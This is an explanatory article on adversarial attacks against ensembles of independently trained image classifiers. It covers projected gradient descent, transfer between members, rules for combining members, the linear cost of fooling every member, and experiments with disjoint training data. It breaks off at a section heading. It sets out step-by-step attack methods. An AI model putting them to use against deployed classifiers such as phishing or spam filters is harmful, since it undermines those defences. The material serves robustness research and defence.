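# Adversarial Attacks on Ensembles of Independently Trained Classifiers

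## Adversarial examples, ensembles and federated models

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one answer, usually because the combination makes fewer mistakes than a single member. An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice. Attacking an ensemble means looking for a small change that makes the combined answer wrong. How much harder this is than attacking a single classifier depends on how similar the members are and what the attacker knows about them.

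By 2004, researchers had shown adversarial attacks on simple spam filters, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks using the networks' gradients. NIST also cites a case involving a commercial ensemble that detects phishing pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the ensemble had marked as uncertain.

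### Scores, margins and budgets

A neural network that classifies images computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat a score of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "truck". The probabilities are then about 80%, 18% and 2%. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, which is 1.5 in this example. An attacker succeeds by pushing the margin below zero.

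*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. For a natural input x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε, called the perturbation budget, a modified input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier misclassifies x′.

For images, D is commonly the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. Another choice, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It permits a large change to a few pixels as long as the rest hardly change. Budgets in the two norms therefore can't be compared directly.

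Papers also differ over what counts as success. Some require that the classifier got the original input right, while others count any change of prediction. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong class, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect a norm, but they defend the convention of bounding changes by one because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

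### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them to resist attack. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

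1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the correct class and Π for the projection, each pass computes

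x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_old, y)) ).

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and 7 or 20 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes only one step.

PGD increases the loss from its starting point, so it can miss a better adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but this conjecture does not cover attackers who use other methods.

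The four steps do not require the target to be a single network. The average of several networks' probabilities also has a gradient, so an attacker who holds every member's parameters can run PGD on the whole ensemble. This takes more computation because each step passes through all the members.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's parameters and can compute its gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and explains that assuming this much knowledge tests a system against the worst case.

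Many attackers have no such access. They can instead train or obtain a surrogate model, run PGD on it, and submit the result to the target, hoping that it transfers (fools the target too). They can also query the target repeatedly and use its answers to build the attack. NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For ensembles, the surrogate approach is more interesting because one member can serve as a surrogate for the others.

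An attacker may also know the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been completely specified and that uses this knowledge. Adaptive attacks matter because a defence can defeat PGD by making the gradients useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, deliberately produced this effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network kept about 82% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but accuracy fell to 0.29% when they rescaled its scores before taking the gradient.

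Defenders try to test against adaptive attacks, but their tests often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. If designers claim that an ensemble's diversity protects it, they should therefore test it with an attack designed around that diversity, since withstanding a default run of PGD is weak evidence of robustness.

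Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Readers can interpret it only if they know the attacker and the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and tested it against several attackers, each with a budget of 8.

| Model on which the attacker ran PGD | Steps | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.3% |
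| A copy of the network with ordinary training | 7 | 86.0% |
| A separately trained copy with the same kind of training | 7 | 64.2% |
| The target itself | 7 | 50.0% |
| The target itself | 20 | 45.8% |

Someone could honestly describe this network as either 86% or 46% robust. Neither attacker in the second and third rows had the target's parameters, but one did far more damage because its surrogate had learned in the same way as the target.

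The attacker's budget matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the correct label. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness that specifies neither the attacker nor the budget is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

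### What independent training covers

Two classifiers are independently trained if neither was used in training the other. They might have the same design and training data and differ only in their random initial parameters, or they might have almost nothing in common.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, sorted these possibilities into a scale. They compared 82 models on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, pairing a typical network with others that differed from it in one of five ways:

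- a new random start
- other training settings, such as the learning rate
- another architecture, meaning the layout of the network
- another training objective
- another, much larger training dataset

For each pair of networks, they counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. This count increased down the list. For the last pair on the list, they averaged the outputs of the typical network (76.5% accurate) and a very differently trained one (75.5%), and the resulting ensemble was 83.4% accurate.

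The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data on how much classifiers differ, because the models that diverged most tended to have a different training objective as well. "Different data" also meant independently collected data, such as captioned images from the web, which is very different from splitting one dataset into random halves. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite discouraging earlier work on random subsets, which found that ensembles whose members were each trained on one subset did no better than a single network trained on all the data.

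Independently trained classifiers can also make correlated errors. If the errors of two classifiers with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ were independent, both would be right or both would be wrong on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of inputs. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this share for all 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet classifiers. The average was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if errors were independent.

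Similar design seems to account for part of the excess. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that the errors of two convolutional networks (the usual design for images) correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. They used training sets of only 2,000 images and did not tune for accuracy, so the correlations may differ in size for better models.

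Higher accuracy also makes models more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate pairs gave the same wrong answer more often, even when the models came from different companies.

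All these figures measure errors on unmodified inputs. An attacker chooses the input, however, and the same perturbation may cause errors in two networks that normally misclassify different photographs. Error correlation is therefore a warning sign for an ensemble under attack, but it does not measure the ensemble's robustness.

### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Models can be combined by averaging their outputs or their weights. Output averaging runs every member on the input and averages the resulting probabilities or scores. An attacker therefore has to fool the combined prediction, and how many members a perturbation must fool depends on the margins. Weight averaging takes the mean of several models' parameters, position by position. This produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than one member, and it leaves no separate members to disagree at prediction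 time.

Averaging the weights of neural networks may not even produce a working model. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged network had a much higher loss on the full training set than either original when the two had started from different random parameters, but a lower loss than both when they had started from the same ones. Part of the explanation is that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same job with the same units in different positions, in which case averaging by position mixes unrelated units.

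The shared start is central to federated learning, in which many clients, for example phones or hospitals, train a model together without handing over their data. The standard method is federated averaging. One round, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, lay it out, goes like this:

1. A central server selects some of the available clients.
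2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each client trains that model further on its own data.
4. The server collects the results and averages them.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

In McMahan and colleagues' version, the average weights each client in proportion to its number of training examples. When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

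A standard federated model learns from many separate datasets, but it is still one model with one set of parameters to attack. Federated training gives it no special resistance. Zizzo and colleagues trained one by plain federated averaging on handwritten characters from 3,500 users. It was 82.61% accurate on clean images and 0.0% accurate under PGD with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The server also sends the model out in the second step of each round, and Avent and colleagues warn that this may give any malicious client white-box access.

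### Simulating clients with different data

Real clients hold different data, as when one person photographs dogs and another photographs food. Such data is called non-IID because it is not "independent and identically distributed". Researchers rarely have access to real clients, so they divide an ordinary dataset unevenly, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one.

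Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally among 100 clients. They drew each client's mix of the ten classes from a distribution whose parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. When α is very large, every client gets about 10% of each class. As α approaches zero, each client ends up with images of only one class. In the most uneven settings, federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on all the data in one place. Changing the server's update rule raised the federated accuracy to 76.9%.

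Two experiments that both report α = 0.5 may have tested ensemble members with quite different degrees of diversity, because papers apply α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide α equally among the classes, so with ten classes each receives α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α. At α = 0.5 with ten classes, a class's share of a client's data averages 10% under both conventions, but its standard deviation is about 24 percentage points under the first and about 12 under the second. A third variant, in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023), divides each class among the clients, so clients differ in how much data they hold as well as in its mix of classes.

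## How many members a perturbation must fool

The usual argument for ensembles as a defence is that an attacker must fool several classifiers at once, which should be harder than fooling one. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) explain that each member has its own set of perturbations that fool it, and that a successful attack on the ensemble must lie where these sets overlap. The attacker may need to fool every member or as few as one, depending on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs.

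### Four rules for combining members

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, define three rules for combining members' outputs. Under unanimity with rejection, the ensemble rejects any input on which its members disagree, so to get a wrong answer the attacker must push every member to the same wrong class. Under majority vote, the ensemble rejects the input unless more than half of the members agree. Fooling three of five members is therefore not enough if the three give different wrong answers. Under output averaging, the attacker has no fixed number of members to fool.

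Another rule is to draw one member at random for each input and use only its answer, which takes no more computation than running a single classifier. If every member is equally likely to be drawn, the attacker's chance of success equals the share of members that the perturbation fools.

Suppose an ensemble averages the outputs of three members that classify inputs into two classes, and the members give the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. A perturbation that lowers the 0.9 to 0.1 without affecting the other two reduces the average from 0.70 to 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its three members are still right. If all three members instead start at 0.9 and the perturbation drives one of them to 0, the average is still 0.6 and the attack fails.

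| Rule | What a wrong answer requires | Members at 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | Members at 0.9, 0.9, 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity with rejection | All members give the same wrong class | Rejected | Rejected |
| Majority vote | More than half give the same wrong class | Right | Right |
| Averaging probabilities | A wrong class has the highest average | Wrong | Right |
| Random draw | The drawn member is wrong | Wrong one time in three | Wrong one time in three |

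Averaging probabilities limits the damage one member can do, because a probability can't go below zero. In a two-class ensemble where every member initially gives the true class probability p, an attacker who drives some of those probabilities to zero causes an error once the share of affected members exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This share is 17% at p = 0.6 and 44% at p = 0.9, and it never exceeds half. If the ensemble averages scores instead, one member can outweigh the others because scores have no lower limit, as with margins of 2, 2 and −5.

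The attacker must still fool at least one member, because if every member ranks the true class above a given wrong class, so does their average. Jonas and Evans use a similar argument to prove that averaging is never safer than unanimity. If all members give the same wrong class, that class also beats the true class in the average, so any input that is safe under averaging is also safe under unanimity. The reverse is false, as the members at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 show.

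They applied this result to networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained ten networks, each to resist attacks on images of one particular digit, and then counted the test images on which they could prove that no perturbation of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale would succeed. The averaging ensemble was provably safe on 85.6% of test images, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to resist attacks on all ten digits. For unanimity they got 85.4%, which seems to contradict the theorem. This happened because they tested the members one at a time and counted an image as safe only if some member could resist every perturbation by itself. That test misses images on which the ensemble is safe because different members resist different perturbations.

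When all members had to agree, the ten-network ensemble misclassified only 0.1% of unmodified images, compared with 5.0% for the single network, but it rejected 9.7% of them. This requirement also helps attackers who only want the ensemble to reject an input, because they can succeed by fooling one member.

### Drawing one member at random

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) analyzed ensembles that draw one member at random for each input. The attacker knows the members and their probabilities of being drawn, but not which one will be drawn. The best perturbation fools the largest share of members, weighted by those probabilities. If all K members are equally likely to be drawn and the attacker can fool each of them on a share η of inputs, the attacker's success rate against the ensemble lies between η/K and η.

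Suppose an attacker can fool each of three members on 20% of images, but no perturbation fools two members at once. If all three are vulnerable on the same images, drawing a member at random lowers the attacker's success rate to 6.7%. If each is vulnerable on a different 20%, the attacker can fool one member in three on 60% of images, which gives 20% again. A majority vote would be right on every image in both cases. An ensemble that averages scores would fail on 60% of images, far more than any one member, if the vulnerable images differ and each mistake is confident enough to outweigh the other two members. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that averaging scores has no worst-case guarantee, even when every member is robust, but that this doesn't make averaging more vulnerable in general.

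For two members, they proved that a random draw improves on the better member exactly when the difference between the members' failure rates is smaller than the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either member but needs a different perturbation for each. The best draw is then an even coin toss. If an attacker can fool each member on 50% of inputs, and needs different perturbations on 10% of all inputs, the coin toss lowers the attacker's success rate from 50% to 45%.

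Real members share most of their weaknesses, so the gains are small. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks on adversarial examples, starting from different random parameters, and drew one at random for each CIFAR-10 image. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 42.0% for a single network, so the attacker's success rate fell from 58% to 54%. The lower bound on that rate for five equal members is about 12%, but these networks could not have reached it because they misclassified about a quarter of the unmodified images.

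Randomised ensembles can also look more robust than they are, because ordinary attacks can miss perturbations that would fool some members. Suppose two members have exactly opposite gradients. Their average gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But a step along either member's own gradient could fool that member and succeed half the time. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack algorithm consistent if it finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists and all members classify the input correctly. Testing with an algorithm that lacks this property overstates the ensemble's robustness.

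*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) models the attack as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation. If no single perturbation fools every classifier, the defender can counter an attacker who always uses the same one by switching to a classifier that perturbation doesn't fool. The attacker may therefore do best by choosing at random among several perturbations.

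### The cost of fooling every member: a linear example

Averaging is the hardest rule to reason about, because the number of members a perturbation must fool depends on how far each member's margin falls. A simplified case gives exact numbers. Suppose there are two classes and each member is linear, so that a perturbation δ changes member i's margin from mᵢ to mᵢ + gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the margin. Suppose also that all K members start with the same margin m, that their gradients have length 1, and that the cosine between any two gradients is r. The gradients all point the same way when r = 1 and are at right angles to each other when r = 0.

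The attacker knows all the members and wants the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that brings the average margin to zero:

1. After the perturbation, the average margin is m + ḡ · δ, where ḡ is the mean of the members' gradients.
2. Moving directly against ḡ lowers this average fastest, so the shortest successful perturbation has length m/‖ḡ‖.
3. The squared length of ḡ is the sum of the K² dot products between gradients, divided by K². Of these products, K equal 1 and the other K(K − 1) equal r, so ‖ḡ‖² = (1 + (K − 1)r)/K.
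4. The shortest successful perturbation therefore has length m · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)r)).

A single member would fail at a distance of m, so the ensemble multiplies the distance the attacker needs by that square root.

The perturbation is δ = −m ḡ/‖ḡ‖². Every gradient has the same dot product with ḡ, equal to ‖ḡ‖², so every member's margin falls by exactly m and all the members reach the decision boundary together. An attacker who wants to defeat the average of evenly matched linear members therefore has to fool every member.

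The same formula gives the cost of fooling only some of the members, if K is replaced by the number that the attacker needs. For an ensemble of five, the results are:

| Attacker's aim | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool at least one member (a random draw then fails at least one time in five) | 1.00m | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| Fool three members (majority vote) | 1.73m | 1.22m | 1.00m |
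| Fool all five (averaging or unanimity) | 2.24m | 1.29m | 1.00m |

Adding members helps much less than making them different. At r = 0, the required perturbation grows with the square root of K, so it would be ten times as large for a hundred members as for one. At any positive r, it levels off at m/√r as K grows. For r = 0.5, this limit is 1.41m, and five members already reach 1.29m.

### Unequal members

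Averaging and unanimity are no longer equivalent when the members differ in margin or gradient length. Suppose two members have margins of 1 and 4, and their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. The smallest perturbation that brings the average margin to zero has length 3.54. It lowers both margins by 2.5, to −1.5 and 1.5, so it fools only the first member. Fooling both would take a perturbation of length 4.12.

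Differences in gradient length matter even more. If both members have a margin of 1 but one gradient is three times as long as the other, a perturbation of length 0.63 is now enough to bring the average margin to zero. The margin of the member with the shorter gradient falls only to 0.8, while the other member's falls to −0.8. The member with the longer gradient therefore accounts for most of the drop in the average. Fooling both members would take a perturbation of length 1.05.

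This is a practical concern for neural networks, whose scores have no fixed scale, so *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) normalises the members' margins before comparing them. It explains that combining members helps because, much as in the linear example, parts of their gradients may cancel, leaving the ensemble with a shorter gradient than a single fragile member has. Equal weights do not guarantee this cancellation when there are only a few members, so the method chooses the weights to increase the ensemble's normalised margins.

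### Attacks computed on one member

So far the attacker has known every member. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that, for linear models, an attacker who has only one member faces a much harder task. A Rashomon set contains all models that perform almost as well as the best one on the training data. They suggest keeping such a set in reserve so that an organisation can switch models when someone attacks the one in use.

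Their theorem concerns an attacker who computes an ℓ2 perturbation of length η against a linear model with weights ŵ. If another linear model has weights w, its margin on the perturbed input falls by

η · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ).

An attack does not lower a model's confidence in the right answer if the model's cosine with the attacked one is zero, and it raises that confidence if the cosine is negative. Models that differ only by a parallel shift of the decision boundary have a cosine of 1, so switching between them gives little protection.

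Applied to the five evenly matched members, the theorem shows how much the attacker's knowledge is worth. A perturbation computed on one member lowers the other four margins by only r times its length, so it needs a length of m/r to fool them all:

| Cosine r between members | Attacker knows one member | Attacker knows all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00m | 1.29m |
| 0.1 | 10.00m | 1.89m |
| 0 | Impossible | 2.24m |

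Diversity can therefore stop transfer completely while only about doubling the perturbation length that an attacker who knows the whole ensemble needs. Even at r = 0, an attacker who knows one member can defeat the average without fooling the others. A perturbation of length 5m reduces the known member's margin to −4m, which cancels the margins of the other four.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer between small decision trees on six datasets, including records of loan applicants and criminal defendants. They attacked the best tree and measured how accurate the other trees in its Rashomon set were on the resulting inputs. Trees whose predictions differed more from the attacked tree's were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. They caution that no single measure of diversity guarantees robustness against every adaptive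 attack.

### Directions that lower every member's confidence

In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) define a diversity condition that an ensemble meets if, for every unmodified image, no direction of change lowers every member's confidence in the correct class. They measure how close an ensemble comes to this with the gradient diversity rating, which is the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence, averaged over a set of test images. A lower rating is better, and an ensemble that meets the condition has a rating of zero.

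A single model has a rating of 0.5 because half of all directions lower its confidence. An ensemble of identical copies has the same rating. For two members whose gradients are at an angle θ, the share of directions that lower both members' confidence is (180° − θ)/360°, which is one quarter when the gradients are orthogonal and zero when they are opposite. Adam and Speciel expect independently trained networks to have roughly orthogonal gradients, which gives K members a rating of about 1/2ᴷ, or 3% for five members.

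This 3% overstates the attacker's difficulty. An attacker who knows the members' gradients doesn't have to try directions at random, because moving against the average of five orthogonal gradients harms every member. In the linear example, this requires a perturbation only 2.24 times as large as attacking one member does, even though the share of directions that harm all five is 16 times smaller than the share that harm a given one.

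Under a linear approximation, some direction harms every member of an ensemble unless a weighted average of the members' gradients, with no negative weights, is exactly zero. Independent training is very unlikely to produce gradients that cancel this way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and five unrelated gradients in 3,072 dimensions will almost never cancel by chance. Designers who want the gradients to cancel have to train the members for it.

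Even then, the condition protects only against perturbations that harm every member, and an ensemble that averages its members can be fooled by a perturbation that harms only some of them. Suppose two members each have a margin of 1, and their gradients point in opposite directions with lengths 1 and 3. Every direction that lowers one margin raises the other, so the condition holds. But a perturbation of length 1 can raise the first margin to 2 and lower the second to −2, which brings the average to zero.

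Adam and Speciel warn against treating the rating as a measure of robustness. Three ordinary networks should have a rating of about 1/8 and three copies of one adversarially trained network a rating of 1/2, but the copies may well be harder to fool. An ensemble in which each member always outputs its own fixed class has a perfect rating of zero but is useless. In their experiments with three-member ensembles on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, ensembles with lower ratings tended to resist attacks better, but at larger budgets PGD often succeeded regardless of the rating.

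### Why multiplying failure rates is misleading

Assuming that the members fail independently simplifies the calculation, but the assumption may not hold. Under it, an attack that fools each of five members 30% of the time fools all five 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵) and at least three 16% of the time. Hsu, Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the chance of fooling a majority vote falls exponentially as the ensemble grows if the attack fools each member less than half the time.

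Correlation between failures can make it much more likely that all members fail together. Suppose that on half of all inputs the five members succeed or fail together, and that on the other half they fail independently. Each member still fails 30% of the time, and the correlation between any two members' failures is 0.5. All five now fail together on 15% of inputs, about 60 times the independent estimate. Adding more members can't bring this below 15%. Hsu, Chen and colleagues also have a theorem for correlated failures, but it guarantees little here because, with these figures, its upper bound on the failure rate of a majority vote never falls below 72%, however many members vote.

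Adam and Speciel propose measuring the discrepancy with a collaboration rating. This is the share of inputs on which an attack pushes all members to the same wrong class, divided by the product of its success rates against the individual members. The rating should be near 1 if the members' adversarial examples are scattered at random, and higher values mean that they overlap. In the two-class version of the correlated illustration, the rating is 62.

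The independence estimate has a further problem when the attacker knows the members, because the attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them fail together. A joint perturbation of length 2.3m fools all five linear members with orthogonal gradients every time, even though a perturbation of the same length aimed at one member has no effect on the others.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, found the same pattern in real networks. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks together, with a penalty to stop attacks on one from transferring to the others. When they ran PGD on a single network with a budget of about 8/255, each of the other three kept between 88.8% and 95.8% accuracy. For one of these attacks, multiplying the three error rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of about 0.02% of images. When Abdelnabi and Fritz ran PGD on the average of all four networks'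 scores with the same budget, no network kept more than 0.1% accuracy, so a single perturbation fooled all four on at least 99.7% of images.

When the attacker left one network out, that network remained accurate. In one such test, it classified 98.4% of the perturbed images correctly, more than the networks' 94% average on unmodified images. Training against transfer had thus made each network hard to attack through the others, but had not prevented a joint attack on all of them.

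### Limits of the linear account

The linear formula applies to the ℓ2 norm, but many image attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, under which orthogonal gradients can provide no benefit. Suppose five equally vulnerable linear members each use a separate set of pixels. Their gradients are orthogonal, so an ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation 2.24 times as large to fool all five as to fool one. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full budget, so changing one member's pixels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others'. The budget that fools one member therefore also fools all five.

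The loss of a real network is also curved, so a gradient only describes how the loss changes for very small perturbations, and its direction can change within the attacker's budget. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained three networks with a penalty that only pushed their gradients apart. Transfer fell at first but then rose again, although the gradients were still moving apart. By the end of training, the networks were only 21% accurate on adversarial examples made on one another. When they penalised transfer directly instead, this accuracy was 85.9%, and combining the two penalties raised it to 96.2%. They suggest that because the loss is not linear, two orthogonal directions can both increase the loss of the same network.

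Uninformative gradients can also make an ensemble seem more robust than it is, as they can with a single network. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built an ensemble that picked at random among three adversarially trained classifiers. Each classifier was behind a small image-processing network that made its gradients almost useless to an attacker. The ensemble was 90.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

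## Networks trained on disjoint data

An attacker with access to one member of an ensemble can do little harm to the others if their gradients are orthogonal to that member's. One simple way to make the members differ is to train them on sets of images that don't overlap. Experiments since 2013 show that this reduces the transfer of attacks between members but doesn't stop it, because models learn much the same things from separate samples of the same kind of data.

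### Early experiments on handwritten digits

One of the two groups that developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013 also tested them across networks trained on separate data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves. They trained a small network and a larger one on the first half, and another small network of the same design on the second. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make the network misclassify it, then tested the altered images on the other two.

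They measured a change by its root mean square over all pixels, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smallest successful changes averaged about 0.06. The group then enlarged the same changes to 0.1 and tested again. The last three columns give each network's error rate:

| Network attacked | Size of change | Small, first half | Larger, first half | Small, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
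| Small, first half | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Larger, first half | 0.06 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Small, second half | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Small, first half | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Larger, first half | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Small, second half | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

At a perturbation size of 0.06, few examples transferred, even between the two networks that shared their training images. The attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so these examples lie barely beyond the attacked network's decision boundary. At 0.1, transfer was 96–98% between networks with the same training images and 22–50% between networks with different ones. Separate data therefore reduced transfer considerably, but the examples still caused far more errors than random noise of the same size, which caused errors on less than 3% of images.

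Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested neural networks and four other types of classifier: logistic regression (a linear model), support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest gap between classes), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They divided 50,000 MNIST images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on every set. They then attacked each model and counted how many of the resulting images fooled the other four models of its type.

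Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94% for every pair of models. The rate between neural networks was at least 49%, and the remaining types were less vulnerable. The neural-network figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 2013 results, because Papernot and colleagues let the attack change every pixel by 0.3, several times the changes in the table. They also counted images that the target would have misclassified anyway.

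When they tested transfer between types of model, they trained every model on all 50,000 images, so those results do not show the effect of separate data. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time. The neural network was much harder to fool with examples made on other models, with error rates as low as 0.82%. An ensemble that took the most common answer of all five models still misclassified 44% of the examples made on logistic regression alone, so mixing types of model did not make it safe from an attacker who knew just one member.

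### Why separate samples share weaknesses

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered the first explanation of transfer across training sets. It argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. If so, two networks that fit similar data should resemble similar linear models, and changing an input in similar directions should fool both.

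Some of these directions can be found without any model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took MNIST images of 3s and 7s, averaged each class, and shifted every image by an ℓ2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The digits stayed easy to read, although this distance is more than twice that of the smallest successful changes in the 2013 experiment, which is about 1.7 in the same units.

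| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Two large random samples of 3s and 7s have almost the same averages, so an attacker could compute nearly the same perturbation from images that no member of the ensemble was trained on.

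For linear classifiers, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that a shared direction must exist. Take a set of images xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and suppose that a linear classifier with weights w and offset b gets them all right:

1. Let w* be the weights of the classifier with the widest gap between the two classes. A standard result says that w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.
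2. It follows that w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b), because the terms in b add up to zero.
3. Every yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive, because the classifier gets every image right. So w · w* is positive too.

Moving an image along w*, away from its own class, therefore lowers the margin of every linear classifier that classifies the whole set correctly, regardless of how it was trained. Classifiers trained on two independent samples from the same distribution will usually classify most of each other's training images correctly too. Charles and colleagues show that, with high probability, a single direction works against both classifiers on a large set of images drawn from both samples.

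The theorem sets no limit on how far the attacker must move, so it also covers changes too large to count as attacks. For example, if someone gradually turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7, any two good classifiers will change their answers at some point. Small changes matter more in practice, and Charles and colleagues leave that case to future work, though they did test it on MNIST with 50 neural networks and 50 support vector machines, each trained on 10,000 random images. Examples made on one network often fooled other networks, but examples made on support vector machines fooled networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

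### Fragile features

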